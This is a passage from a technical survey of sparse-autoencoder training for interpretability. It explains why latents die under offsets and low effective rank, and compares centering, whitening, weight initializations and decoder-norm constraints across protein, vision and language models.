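The formula can rank dead rates well without predicting them accurately. On several layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M, two protein models, 5–15% fewer latents were dead by ReLU than the formula predicted. The derivation assumes a normally distributed signal, but on these layers the signal has heavy tails. On layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal over 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution, so some latents that the formula counts as dead did activate. The ReLU formula is best read as an upper limit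 on the dead rate, and it is close when the tails are near normal.

Each token should also be normalized before computing γ. Differences in token norm don't affect latent death under TopK, but they inflate σ, which makes γ too small. On the vision model DINOv3-7B, γ computed without this step correlated negatively with death across layers (−0.61), because the layers with the worst offsets also had the most uneven token norms. Normalizing typically raised γ by a factor of 5.3 on DINOv3-7B, 2.5 on GPT-2 and 1.1 on ESM3.

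### Why training repairs the damage slowly

The decoder bias can learn μ, which removes the shift. Stevens's advice to let the bias learn the mean during training depends on this. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic activations for up to 2 million steps to see how long the bias takes to learn μ, and found that latents recover in two separate ways.

Latents that are dead because they never make the top k recover when the values of competing latents fall. Early in training, the latents most aligned with μ fire on every token and learn to reconstruct μ. Their decoder columns have length one, so their values must be about as large as the norm of μ, which raises the threshold for entering the top k. Once they have learned to reconstruct μ, their values fall and the threshold drops, so other latents can fire. At γ = 20 this took about 200,000 steps, even in runs with a frozen decoder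 bias.

Latents that are dead by ReLU can recover only if the decoder bias moves. At γ = 20, their number fell slowly over the remaining 1.8 million steps but did not reach zero. When the decoder bias was frozen, they stayed dead.

The bias moved slowly when the offset was large. At γ of 5 or less, it reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had reached about 90% of μ at γ = 20 but only 50–70% at γ of 30 or more, where 75–90% of latents were still dead.

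One reason the bias learns the mean μ more slowly than the latents do is that a latent multiplies its weights by the input, so a small change in a weight has a large effect when the input is large. A weight row of length one can capture μ just by turning towards it, however long μ is. The bias has no such multiplier, so it must grow to the full length of μ. Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs, moves a parameter by roughly its learning rate at each step. At 10⁻³, the highest rate that Simon and colleagues tried on real activations, 100,000 steps can move each coordinate of the bias by about 100. AlphaFold3's mean has a length of about 80,000, mostly from a handful of coordinates. After 100,000 steps on each of AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the mean.

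The latents also slow the bias's movement towards μ, because once they have learned to reconstruct μ, little error remains to push the bias further. The bias reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps when the researchers froze all the weights, but only 87% after a million steps when the weights were trained too.

γ predicts how many latents start out dead, but the time they take to recover depends on the absolute length of μ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and begin with about 98% of latents dead, but ESM3's mean is 160 times shorter. After the same amount of training, 83% of ESM3's latents were dead, while AlphaFold3 was still at 98%. Dividing the whole dataset by one constant should therefore speed up recovery, since it shortens μ, but it can't lower the initial death rate because it leaves γ unchanged.

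The same reasoning probably explains a milder result from Gao and colleagues. They note that the learning rate of the decoder bias should in principle grow with the norm of the data, but they found that a very wide range of learning rates made little difference to quality. They normalized every activation to length one and started the bias at the geometric median, so it had to move very little.

### Why AuxK does not speed the bias up

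Simon and colleagues tracked the decoder bias at five values of γ from 8 to 50, and its path was almost the same with and without AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations, so a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient from this loss either.

AuxK still lowered the number of latents dead by ReLU, by preventing new deaths. When the top-k threshold falls, some live latents overshoot, drop below zero and get stuck there. Without AuxK, about one latent newly died by ReLU for every two that recovered from death by TopK at γ = 20. At 30 and above, new deaths and recoveries roughly balanced, so the total number of dead latents looked flat even though many were changing state. AuxK gives gradient to latents that have positive pre-activations but aren't in the top k, which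 helps keep them above zero. It kept the extra deaths close to zero up to γ = 20 but no longer prevented them at 30, where most of the latents dead by ReLU have also been dead since initialization and get no gradient from AuxK.

The results at high γ vary between experiments. In one synthetic experiment at γ = 40, AuxK reduced the number of dead latents to about that of a centred SAE after some 800,000 steps. In a sweep over learning rates at the same γ, more than 84% of latents were dead at every rate except the highest, with or without AuxK.

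### What centering changes

Starting the decoder bias at the centre of the activations removes the shift and adds no computation when running the SAE. Simon and colleagues call this mean-centering, although they use the geometric median by default. At initialization, it cut dead latents from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, without any auxiliary loss. On layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, an ordinary TopK SAE finished training with about 75% of its latents dead, and one with AuxK finished with about 25% dead. The centred SAE stayed near zero throughout training.

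The rescued latents were also useful. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot and counted those that at least one latent could identify with an F1 score above 0.7 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

| Latents | Concepts found, not centred | Concepts found, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

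A centred SAE with 2,048 latents found more concepts than an uncentred one with four times as many. The counts overstate how much of biology the SAEs cover, because the 187 concepts include only those, out of 833, that were already at least moderately detectable in a related protein model. The comparison between centred and uncentred SAEs is still fair, because both were tested on the same concepts.

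Per-token normalization is a weaker substitute for subtracting the mean activation. On ESM3, LayerNorm with rescaling to length √d lowered the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE found fewer concepts than the one trained on uncentred activations.

Low-γ language models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of small open models, gain little from centering. At layer 11 of GPT-2, 33% of latents are dead at initialization without centering and none are with it, but training recovers from that many dead latents on its own. Every language model in the study had some configuration that finished with no dead latents. Stevens's advice to start the bias at zero is therefore reasonable for models like these, but risky for an unfamiliar model, whose γ can be measured in one pass over a sample of activations.

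Centering prevents only the dead latents that the offset causes. It still leaves 73% of latents dead on the genomic model Evo1, whose activations vary in very few directions, and a strong sparsity penalty can still kill latents later in training. Centering also doesn't make every type of SAE usable. On AlphaFold3, a centred JumpReLU SAE had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents were active per token when the target was 64.

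The choice between the mean and the geometric median made no practical difference on 15 of the 19 models. On the other four, a few tokens with extreme norms, like those that distort the scaling constant, made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long. On three of those four, they also pointed it well away from the typical token. For each model, the table gives the share of latents dead at initialization at the layer where the two methods differed most. ModernBERT is a text encoder.

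| Model | Not centred | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

On three of the four, centering on the mean was worse than not centering. Simon and colleagues compute the geometric median from only 500 tokens, so there is little reason to prefer the mean.

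### What the encoder bias does

Centering makes the average pre-activation zero (before the encoder bias). If each latent's pre-activations are spread evenly around zero, a ReLU latent fires on half of all tokens, so an SAE with 131,072 latents would have about 65,000 firing on each token. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) argued that autoencoder training needs to include an encoder bias, because a unit with an average pre-activation of zero can be sparse only if most inputs leave it below its firing threshold. With a negative encoder bias, a latent fires only when the dot product of its encoder row and the centered activation exceeds the magnitude of the bias.

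Anthropic's 2025 recipe for JumpReLU SAEs sets this threshold from data. It chooses each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of a sample of activations, where m is the number of latents. For m = 131,072 that is 7.6%, and about 10,000 latents initially fire on each token whatever the dictionary size. This is far more than a finished SAE should use, and the sparsity penalty, which starts at zero, reduces the number during training. The rule can't work as stated for fewer than 10,000 latents, since the required rate would exceed 100%.

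The rule also corrects for the offset in the encoder, even though Anthropic's recipe starts the decoder bias at zero and never subtracts it from the encoder's input. To make a latent fire on 7.6% of tokens, the encoder bias must set the threshold so that the top 7.6% of that latent's own pre-activations exceed it. Those pre-activations include the shift w_i · μ, so the bias cancels it, and no latent starts out dead however large γ is. The reconstruction still lacks the mean at first, and either the decoder bias or some of the latents must learn to supply it.

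Anthropic's researchers think this initialization is important for avoiding dead latents, but they say they haven't extensively ablated their choices, and they give no comparison with and without it. Simon and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to expect a benefit on high-γ models. The case is weaker on low-γ models, and Stevens uses a standard random initialization for the encoder bias. OpenMOSS starts each encoder bias from the latent's mean pre-activation. Its encoder doesn't subtract the decoder bias either, so this is the step that can cancel the shift. This step doesn't make the latents sparse by itself, but that matters less for a TopK SAE.

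The encoder bias matters much less in a TopK SAE, because adding the same number to every latent's pre-activation leaves the ranking unchanged, and the top-k rule already sets a threshold on each token. Gao and colleagues removed the encoder bias from an SAE trained on GPT-2 small with about 128,000 latents and k = 32. The error at convergence did not change, though the SAE converged slightly more slowly. They suspect that the encoder's learning rate may have confounded the difference in speed, but did not investigate further. The result is weak evidence about ReLU or JumpReLU SAEs, where the encoder bias helps determine how many latents fire.

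### Adjusting the encoder bias throughout training

A calibrated start sets the firing rates only at the first step. Group Bias Adaptation, the method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), keeps correcting them during training. The optimizer trains everything except the encoder biases. These start at zero, and a separate rule adjusts them every 50 steps. If a latent's recent firing rate is above a target, the rule lowers its bias by a small fraction of its largest recent pre-activation. If the latent fires on fewer than one token in a million, the rule raises its bias by a small fraction of the average largest pre-activation in its group. The activations have length one, and the biases stay between −1 and 0.

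A single target firing rate would suit either common features or rare ones, but not both, so Chen and colleagues divide the latents into ten equal groups with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. These targets are upper limits, because the rule raises a latent's rate only if the latent has almost stopped firing. The bias cannot go below −1, so a few latents can still exceed their targets, which the method needs for features that occur on more than 10% of tokens.

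The method was tested on MLP outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with about 66,000 latents and 100 million training tokens. At equal sparsity, its reconstruction error was clearly lower than that of an L1 penalty and close to that of TopK. Using ten groups also worked better than using a single target. However, the nearest TopK match had k = 300, and *SAEBench* found that most differences between methods fade at that sparsity, so the methods may differ more at lower L0.

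Chen and colleagues call the method nearly tuning-free, and their ablation mostly supports this. Results changed little once there were at least ten groups and the highest target was large enough. Chen and colleagues recommend a highest target between 10% and 50%, and lowering it to 5% raised the error.

The rule can revive a latent without any gradient, which an ordinary encoder bias can't do. But it can't raise a bias above zero, so it can only undo its own earlier reductions and can't revive latents that are dead because of a large offset. A latent whose encoder row points away from the mean has a negative pre-activation even at a bias of zero, and it stays inactive until the decoder bias has learned the mean.

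## Initial encoder and decoder weights

The initial weights determine whether a latent that fires improves or worsens the reconstruction, while the biases determine which latents can fire at the start of training. Most recipes initialize the decoder columns in random directions and then set the encoder rows to match.

### Why the two should point the same way

Transpose initialization starts each encoder row parallel to its latent's decoder column. Training then updates the two separately, so they can stop being parallel, whereas weight tying keeps them equal throughout.

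Let y be an activation after subtracting the decoder bias, and suppose that only one latent fires, with value f and a decoder column v of length one. Adding f v to the reconstruction changes the squared error by

```
‖y − f v‖² − ‖y‖²  =  f² − 2f (v · y)
```

If the encoder row equals v and the encoder bias is zero, then f = v · y and the change is −f², so the error falls on every token where the latent fires. If v is unrelated to the encoder row, v · y is negative as often as positive, so the change averages +f².

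If y = (3, 2) and the encoder row is (1, 0), then f = 3. With the decoder column (1, 0), the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared error falls from 13 to 4. With the decoder column (0.6, −0.8), the reconstruction is (1.8, −2.4) and the squared error rises from 13 to 20.8.

A random encoder-decoder pair sometimes reduces the error by chance, but rarely in a TopK SAE. With 131,072 latents and k = 32, the selected pre-activations are on average about 3.7 times the typical size. A latent reduces the error only if v · y is more than half of its activation f, which happens about 3% of the time for a random decoder column v.

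The same arithmetic gives a rough starting error for the whole SAE. With d = 768 and encoder rows of length one, the squares of the 32 winning values add up to about 0.58‖y‖². Random decoder columns add this amount to the error, so the SAE starts at about 1.58‖y‖², which is worse than the ‖y‖² from using no latents. With transposed columns, it starts at about 0.75‖y‖². This reduction of 0.25‖y‖² is smaller than 0.58‖y‖² because the winning columns all point partly towards y and so overlap.

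Gao and colleagues found in an ablation on GPT-2 small, with this dictionary size and k, that transpose initialization substantially reduced the error. This initialization was also one of the two most effective remedies for dead latents in their SAEs.

Initializing the encoder and decoder as transposes of each other works only when the SAE reads from and writes to the same place. A transcoder's encoder and decoder directions belong to different spaces, so Anthropic's 2025 recipe draws its encoder weights independently. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) matches the two directions in Lorsa, a sparse replacement for an attention layer, by passing each unit's input direction through the weights of an original attention head and using the result as the unit's output direction.

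### How large the weights should be

If both the encoder row and the decoder column have length r, each latent's contribution to the reconstruction scales with r². In a ReLU SAE with zero biases, about half of the m latents fire at the start, and together they produce roughly

```
x̂ ≈ (m r² / 2d) x
```

The initial reconstruction has the right length when r = √(2d/m), which is about 0.11 for d = 768 and m = 131,072. If m grows to a million latents while r stays at 0.1, the initial reconstruction is almost seven times too long.

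This probably explains why the starting error rose with m in the recipe Anthropic described in April 2024. That recipe started the decoder columns at a fixed length between 0.05 and 1, depending on d and m, and set the encoder to the decoder's transpose. Anthropic called the choice unprincipled and suggested 0.1 for most cases. It thought the rising error might cause trouble for very large dictionaries, and that a better initialization might remove the need for gradient clipping. By the formula, lengths of 1 and 0.05 suit dictionaries of 2d and 800d latents, so the range is sensible, but no single length suits every dictionary size.

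Anthropic's 2025 recipe draws each decoder weight uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, which gives columns a length of about 0.58. It then sets the encoder to the decoder's transpose multiplied by d/m, which is 1/32 for d = 4,096 and m = 131,072. If every latent contributed its pre-activation, the total would be x/3 for any dictionary size, because the d/m factor cancels the growth with m. The actual starting reconstruction also depends on the threshold and on the recipe's calibrated encoder biases. Anthropic doesn't report how much the d/m factor helps compared with a plain transpose.

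In their TopK SAEs, Gao and colleagues keep the decoder columns at unit norm and scale the encoder so that reconstructions have the same norm as the inputs. The required factor lies between 1/√k and 1/k, because the sum of the k selected columns grows in proportion to √k if they are nearly orthogonal and to k if they all point towards the input. The second case applies to extremely wide dictionaries, where some random columns lie very close to any input.

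In the ablation, this scaling had no effect when combined with transpose initialization and made results slightly worse when used alone. One possible reason is that there was little to correct, because with the ablation's settings, encoder rows of length one would already give reconstructions about 96% as long as the input.

Another approach is a grid search, which tries several starting lengths and keeps the one with the lowest initial error. OpenMOSS recommends this in its training library. Wang and colleagues used it for their TopK SAEs but found that the length had little effect within a reasonable range. Anthropic's fixed 2025 range for the decoder weights gave them similar results. The search takes little compute, so there is little harm in running it, but the evidence suggests that the directions of the weights matter more than their size.

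Both findings come from TopK SAEs, which are insensitive to scale. The size of the encoder weights should matter more in a JumpReLU SAE with a fixed starting threshold, unless something like Anthropic's calibrated encoder bias corrects the firing rates.

### Starting from the data

Random directions ignore where the activations are. An alternative is to start each latent from an actual activation. OSU NLP Group's *Datapoint Initialization* credits this idea independently to Anthropic and to Pierre Peigné. Its recipe has four steps:

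1. Pick m random activations and subtract their mean μ.
2. Blend each with a standard random initialization vector r, using w = p(x − μ) + (1 − p)r.
3. Use the blended vectors as the encoder rows.
4. Set the decoder to the transpose of the encoder.

OSU NLP Group reports that Anthropic suggests p = 0.8 for SAEs and p = 0.4 for weakly causal crosscoders, a variant that handles several layers of the language model at once. These values differ enough that p probably needs tuning for each setting. The relative lengths of the random row and the activation also matter. A standard random row has length around one, while an activation scaled in the usual way has length √d, or 64 for d = 4,096. Unless the activation is rescaled first, it makes up nearly all of the blend even at p = 0.4.

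Starting a latent along an activation can be expected to help because an activation should be a sum of a few of the features the SAE is meant to find. Suppose an activation is the sum of 50 features of equal size at right angles to each other. A latent that starts along this activation has a cosine similarity of 0.14 with each feature, while a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.016 to any given feature. Training still has to separate the 50 features mixed in the latent.

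Rare features benefit least from initializing weights with sampled activations. A random sample of 131,072 activations has only a 12% chance of containing a feature that occurs once in a million tokens. The post *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* makes the same point and recommends including rare features in the starting sample. This is difficult with real activations because nobody knows in advance which tokens contain rare features.

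A related choice is to use cluster centres as the starting directions. Averaging similar activations cancels some of what is specific to each token, which could give cleaner directions. But it should also favour common features even more, since a feature present in only one member of a large cluster almost disappears from the average. Archetypal SAEs tie the decoder columns to the data throughout training, not only at initialization, though researchers dispute their benefits.

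There is little evidence for these methods. In early toy experiments with known features, starting from data points sped up the first phase of feature recovery. Stevens recommends the blended recipe and says it works empirically, but gives no comparison with a random transpose start. Better measurements exist for a method that takes only a set of directions from the data and leaves the rest random. It was developed for activations that vary much more in some directions than in others.

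### Attention outputs

Wang and colleagues measured how evenly activations spread over their d dimensions. They subtracted the mean, found the principal directions (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) and computed

```
effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j)
```

where p_j is direction j's share of the total standard deviation. If 100 directions vary equally and the rest not at all, the effective rank is 100.

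The effective rank was about 60% of d for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This pattern held across layers, datasets and several families of language models. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, recovering 99% of the language model's loss required the top 39% of directions for the attention output, compared with more than 95% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Attention outputs have a lower effective rank partly because the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads shrinks some directions much more than others.

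SAEs trained on attention outputs also had more dead latents than those trained on the residual stream. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, the shares of dead latents at layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama-3.1 8B were 90%, 80% and 70% for attention outputs and 7%, 46% and 0.3% for the residual stream. Effective rank can't fully explain these differences, because it was almost the same for the residual stream at layers 15 and 23 (3,611 and 3,634), where the dead shares were very different. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between effective rank and dead latents but leave the mechanism unresolved. Their SAEs started with both biases at zero, so an offset in the activations may have contributed.

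### Active Subspace Initialization

Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, starts every latent inside the directions that vary most:

```
V      =  top d_init principal directions, as columns
W_dec  ←  V Vᵀ W_dec      (W_dec starts random)
W_enc  =  W_decᵀ
```

Multiplying by V Vᵀ removes the part of each decoder column that lies outside the span of the chosen directions. The loss function doesn't change, and training can move the latents back out of that span.

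The table compares this initialization with an ordinary TopK SAE and with one trained with AuxK, the auxiliary loss for dead latents. All the SAEs have 32,768 latents and were trained on attention outputs.

| Model and layer | Dead: TopK | Dead: AuxK | Dead: Active Subspace | Normalized MSE: TopK | Normalized MSE: AuxK | Normalized MSE: Active Subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
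| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 | 0.312 | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

The new initialization had 5–12% less error than ordinary TopK and 0.1–3% less than AuxK. It had the lowest error on all five layers, even though it left more latents dead than AuxK did on three of them, so a lower dead count doesn't always mean a better reconstruction. At layer 15, the difference in error was far larger than the variation across 15 random seeds.

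The choice of directions matters more than their number. In a control experiment, starting the latents in a random subspace of the same size made every measure worse. With d = 4,096, any d_init from 256 to 2,048 worked acceptably, and Wang and colleagues used 768. OpenMOSS recommends about half of d, the upper end of that range. If d_init is too small, the latents crowd together and may miss directions that the reconstruction needs.

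The extra live latents seem to be of normal quality. In a blind rating of how consistent each latent's activations were, 31 of 50 latents from the SAE initialized inside the subspace scored 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 30 of 50 from the ordinary TopK SAE. The subspace-initialized SAE also reconstructed the directions outside the subspace with slightly lower error than the ordinary SAE.

Some of the benefit may come from removing part of the activations' mean. The principal directions are computed from centred activations, so the projection also stops the encoder rows from responding to any part of the mean that lies outside those directions. An SAE whose decoder bias starts at the centre of the activations might therefore gain less.

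The method made little difference on the residual stream at layer 15, where the activations vary in nearly all directions. It also helped little or not at all when many latents fired early in training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a TopK SAE whose k started high and then fell, and with Anthropic's 2025 JumpReLU settings, which also start with a high L0. When L0 stays near d/2 for long, the latents drift out of the subspace before the SAE becomes sparse. The method did work on a JumpReLU SAE that started with a low L0.

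For schedules that start dense, Wang and colleagues suggest first training on activations projected onto their top principal directions. Once L0 reaches its target range, the projection can be merged into the SAE's weights and training can continue in the full space.

The new initialization also has limits at large scale. With a million latents, 87% of an ordinary TopK SAE's latents were dead. The new initialization alone reduced this share. It left more latents dead than AuxK did, but its error was lower. To get below 1%, Wang and colleagues also needed SparseAdam, which updates a latent's weights only when the latent has a nonzero gradient.

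### When a handful of directions hold almost all the variance

In the genomic model Evo1, a much more extreme case, Simon and colleagues found that 4 of the 4,096 principal directions account for 99% of the variance. Centering reduced the share of latents dead at initialization from 96% to 73%, and 58% were still dead after training.

None of the remaining dead latents had permanently negative pre-activations, but they never ranked in the top k. Suppose that centred activations vary along only one direction u, so that each is s × u for some number s. A latent's pre-activation is then s times the dot product of its encoder row with u. The same k latents rank highest whenever s is positive, and another k do whenever s is negative, so at most 2k latents can fire, which is 128 of 8,192 for k = 64. If activations vary along a few more directions, more latents can reach the top k, but most still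 never do, because their pre-activations rise and fall with those of stronger latents without overtaking them.

PCA whitening removes this imbalance by changing the activations. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations so that each coordinate is one principal direction, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

```
x_white = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ (x − μ)
```

Here V holds all d principal directions and Λ their variances. After whitening, every direction has variance 1, so no encoder row has an advantage because of its direction. Whitening reduced the share of latents dead at initialization to 0% on all 19 models that Simon and colleagues tested, but it doesn't guarantee that latents stay alive during training.

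Z-scoring, which rescales each original coordinate to unit variance, is simpler but only reduced the share of dead latents for Evo1 from 73% to 49%. The dominant directions usually involve many coordinates, and z-scoring doesn't remove the correlations between those coordinates.

Whitening also changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct. If one direction has 1,000 times the variance of another, a 10% error along it adds 1,000 times as much to the reconstruction loss in the original activations, but the same amount after whitening. The SAE therefore uses latents on directions that barely vary in the original activations, and these may carry little useful structure. Undoing the whitening to put the reconstruction back into the model magnifies errors in the high-variance directions.

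Whitening may still be worthwhile. According to Simon and colleagues, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) found that it improved feature quality on SAEBench, and attributed the improvement to whitening making the optimization problem closer to convex and so easier to solve.

Partial whitening replaces each variance λ_j with λ_j^(1−α), where α = 0 is centering alone and α = 1 is full whitening. When Simon and colleagues applied it to Evo1, the share of latents dead at initialization reached zero at α of about 0.6. At that setting, a 1,000-fold difference in variance shrinks to about 16-fold, so high-variance directions still have more weight in the loss.

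Active Subspace Initialization keeps the original loss but doesn't solve Evo1's problem. For any d_init in the range Wang and colleagues recommend, the subspace still contains the dominant directions, and they still dominate. Death rates were low only with d_init = 1 or 2, which starts the whole dictionary on a line or in a plane. The method's best results are on attention outputs, whose variance is spread over hundreds or thousands of directions. Simon and colleagues studied mainly the residual stream, so their tests don't show whether whitening would do better on attention outputs.

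Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of d. This figure can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' 60%, because Simon and colleagues calculate effective rank from each direction's share of the variance, not of the standard deviation, which gives strong directions more weight. For two directions with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75 using standard deviations and 1.38 using variances.

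The 2% threshold is also only a rough guide. The table shows four models whose first transformer layer has an effective rank below 2%.

| Model | Effective rank as a share of d | Dead before centering | Dead after centering | Dead after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-3B (protein) | 1.22% | 98.1% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DINOv2-L (vision) | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ESM3 (protein) | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
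| ProGen2-Large (protein) | 1.85% | 51.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

DINOv2-L has a lower effective rank than ESM3 but hardly any dead latents after centering. The share of latents that never fire in a newly initialized, centered SAE is easy to measure on a sample of activations and shows directly whether whitening is needed. Even a share of 20–25% may not justify whitening, since Simon and colleagues expect training to revive most of those latents.

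## Constraints on the weights during training

An SAE with an L1 penalty needs some control over the length of its decoder columns. Otherwise, training can lower the penalty by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the columns to compensate, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and the latents no sparser. Some recipes also limit how much each encoder row can differ from its decoder column.

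### The loophole in the L1 penalty

Halving a latent's encoder row and encoder bias halves its value on every token. Doubling its decoder column then restores the original reconstruction, so the L1 penalty on that latent falls by half while the rest of the loss stays the same.

The table shows this for the toy SAE from the first section, using the token with activation (4, 3) and λ = 0.4. The last column shows a penalty that multiplies each latent value by the length of its decoder column.

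| Length of decoder columns | Latent values | Squared error | L1 penalty | Penalty weighted by column length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8, 1.8 | 0.08 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 1.4, 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 0.28, 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.184 | 1.84 |

Lengthening the decoder columns by a factor of c has the same effect on the loss as dividing λ by c. Since c has no upper limit, the penalty can get arbitrarily close to zero while the same number of latents stay active. Gradient descent would lengthen the columns gradually, so a run with no constraint on their length would behave as if λ kept falling.

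Sparse coding, an older family of methods for learning dictionaries, has long used a constraint that closes the loophole. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which rescales each dictionary column to length one after every update. The paper gives a different reason for the rescaling: it stops a few columns with large weights from dominating the reconstruction.

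### Keeping the columns at length one

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the paper behind Anthropic's 2023 design, define each latent's direction as a vector of length one. The usual way to enforce this adds two operations to each training step. For a decoder column v with gradient g:

```
g ← g − (g · v) v        remove the part of the gradient parallel to v
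v ← Adam update using g
v ← v / ‖v‖              reset the length to one
```

With plain gradient descent, removing the part of the gradient parallel to the column v would be almost redundant, because that part only changes the column's length, which is then reset. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) states that, to leading order, resetting the length and removing the parallel part move the column in the same way.

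Adam breaks this equivalence because it treats each coordinate separately. It keeps a running average of each coordinate's gradient and another of its square, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. Coordinates with large and small gradients therefore move by similar amounts. For example, if a column is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient on every step only pushes it to grow longer, gradient descent moves it along (0.6, 0.8), and resetting the length returns it to where it started. Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 moves both coordinates by about 0.001, to (0.601, 0.801). After the reset the column is (0.60016, 0.79988), so it has turned slightly towards the diagonal even though the gradient had no component that would turn it.

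With an L1 penalty, the gradient keeps pushing the decoder columns of active latents to grow, because shrinkage leaves those latents' activations too small and the remaining error points partly along their columns. The part of the gradient parallel to each column also inflates Adam's running average of squared gradients, which makes the useful part of each update smaller. Removing the parallel part before passing the gradient to Adam prevents both effects.

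The column lengths still need to be reset after the parallel gradients are removed, because Adam's per-coordinate scaling can reintroduce a change in length, and even a step exactly perpendicular to a vector makes it slightly longer. The post *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports a run in which the code removed the parallel gradients but never reset the lengths. The column lengths carried "some real signal" as a result, and the author warns that this may have affected the other results.

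Recent papers still use this procedure, with small variations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* resets the columns to length one just before each optimizer step instead of after it. The columns are therefore slightly off length one when training ends, so they are normalized once more, and the encoder is rescaled to compensate.

Another option is to store an unconstrained matrix and divide each column by its length whenever the SAE runs. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) does this for ReLU SAEs on attention-head queries, and sets a small minimum on the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With this method, the length of a stored column doesn't affect the loss, so the column's gradient has no component parallel to the column to remove. This is simpler to implement because it works with an unmodified optimizer.

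Stevens points out that columns of length one also make latent values easier to compare. Otherwise, a latent with a short column needs a larger value than one with a long column to make a contribution of the same size to the reconstruction.

### Weighting the penalty by column length

The alternative is to let the columns have any length and change the penalty:

```
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖v_i‖
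```

Here f_i is latent i's value and v_i is its decoder column. Halving f_i and doubling v_i leaves the product unchanged, as the last column of the toy table shows. Anthropic adopted this penalty in its April 2024 recipe and believed it was the most important change since the 2023 design.

Fixing the decoder columns at length one and weighting the L1 penalty by column length have the same best solutions. Any SAE with free column lengths can be rescaled to columns of length one without changing its reconstructions or its weighted penalty, which then equals the ordinary L1 penalty. The weighted penalty therefore causes as much shrinkage as the ordinary one, and any advantage must come from how training reaches a solution.

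One possible advantage of leaving column lengths free is that short columns turn faster. Adam's steps are roughly the same size for columns of any length, so a step turns a column of length 0.1 through about ten times the angle it would turn a column of length 1. Anthropic's recipe starts most columns at a length of about 0.1. Free lengths also remove the need to correct Adam's updates after every step.

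The evidence for the change is encouraging but indirect. With the 2023 design, Anthropic's larger dictionaries often had a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical latents. With the 2024 recipe, Anthropic trained dictionaries of several million latents without these problems. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, even without a method for reviving them. But Anthropic says it did not ablate every decision, and it gives no comparison in which only the penalty differs. Gao and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly either. They used columns of length one for their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small and the weighted penalty for those on GPT-4.

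### SAEs without an L1 penalty

A TopK SAE has no penalty on latent values, so shrinking them and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate doesn't lower the loss. This rescaling doesn't lower a penalty on the number of active latents either, as in JumpReLU SAEs, because a latent whose value and threshold are both halved still counts as one active latent.

Gao and colleagues call decoder normalization optional for TopK autoencoders. It slightly lowered reconstruction error in their ablation on GPT-2 small, so they used it in all their experiments.

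They don't explain the improvement, but the way TopK selects latents suggests a reason. Suppose one latent has value 2 and a column of length 1, and another has value 1 and a column of length 3. The second would add a longer vector to the reconstruction, but with k = 1 the SAE keeps the first. When all columns have length 1, ranking latents by value also ranks them by the size of their contribution.

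### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Weight tying, which keeps each encoder row equal to its decoder column, nearly halves the number of weights. It also gives each latent a single direction, which researchers can use both to detect a concept and to strengthen it by adding that direction to the activation. Even without other constraints, tying prevents training from lowering the L1 penalty by shrinking an encoder row while growing its decoder column.

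The case against tying the encoder and decoder weights is that detecting a feature and writing it back are different tasks when features overlap. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a token contains the first with size 2 and the second with size 1. The token's activation is (2.6, 0.8).

| | Tied encoder | Untied encoder |
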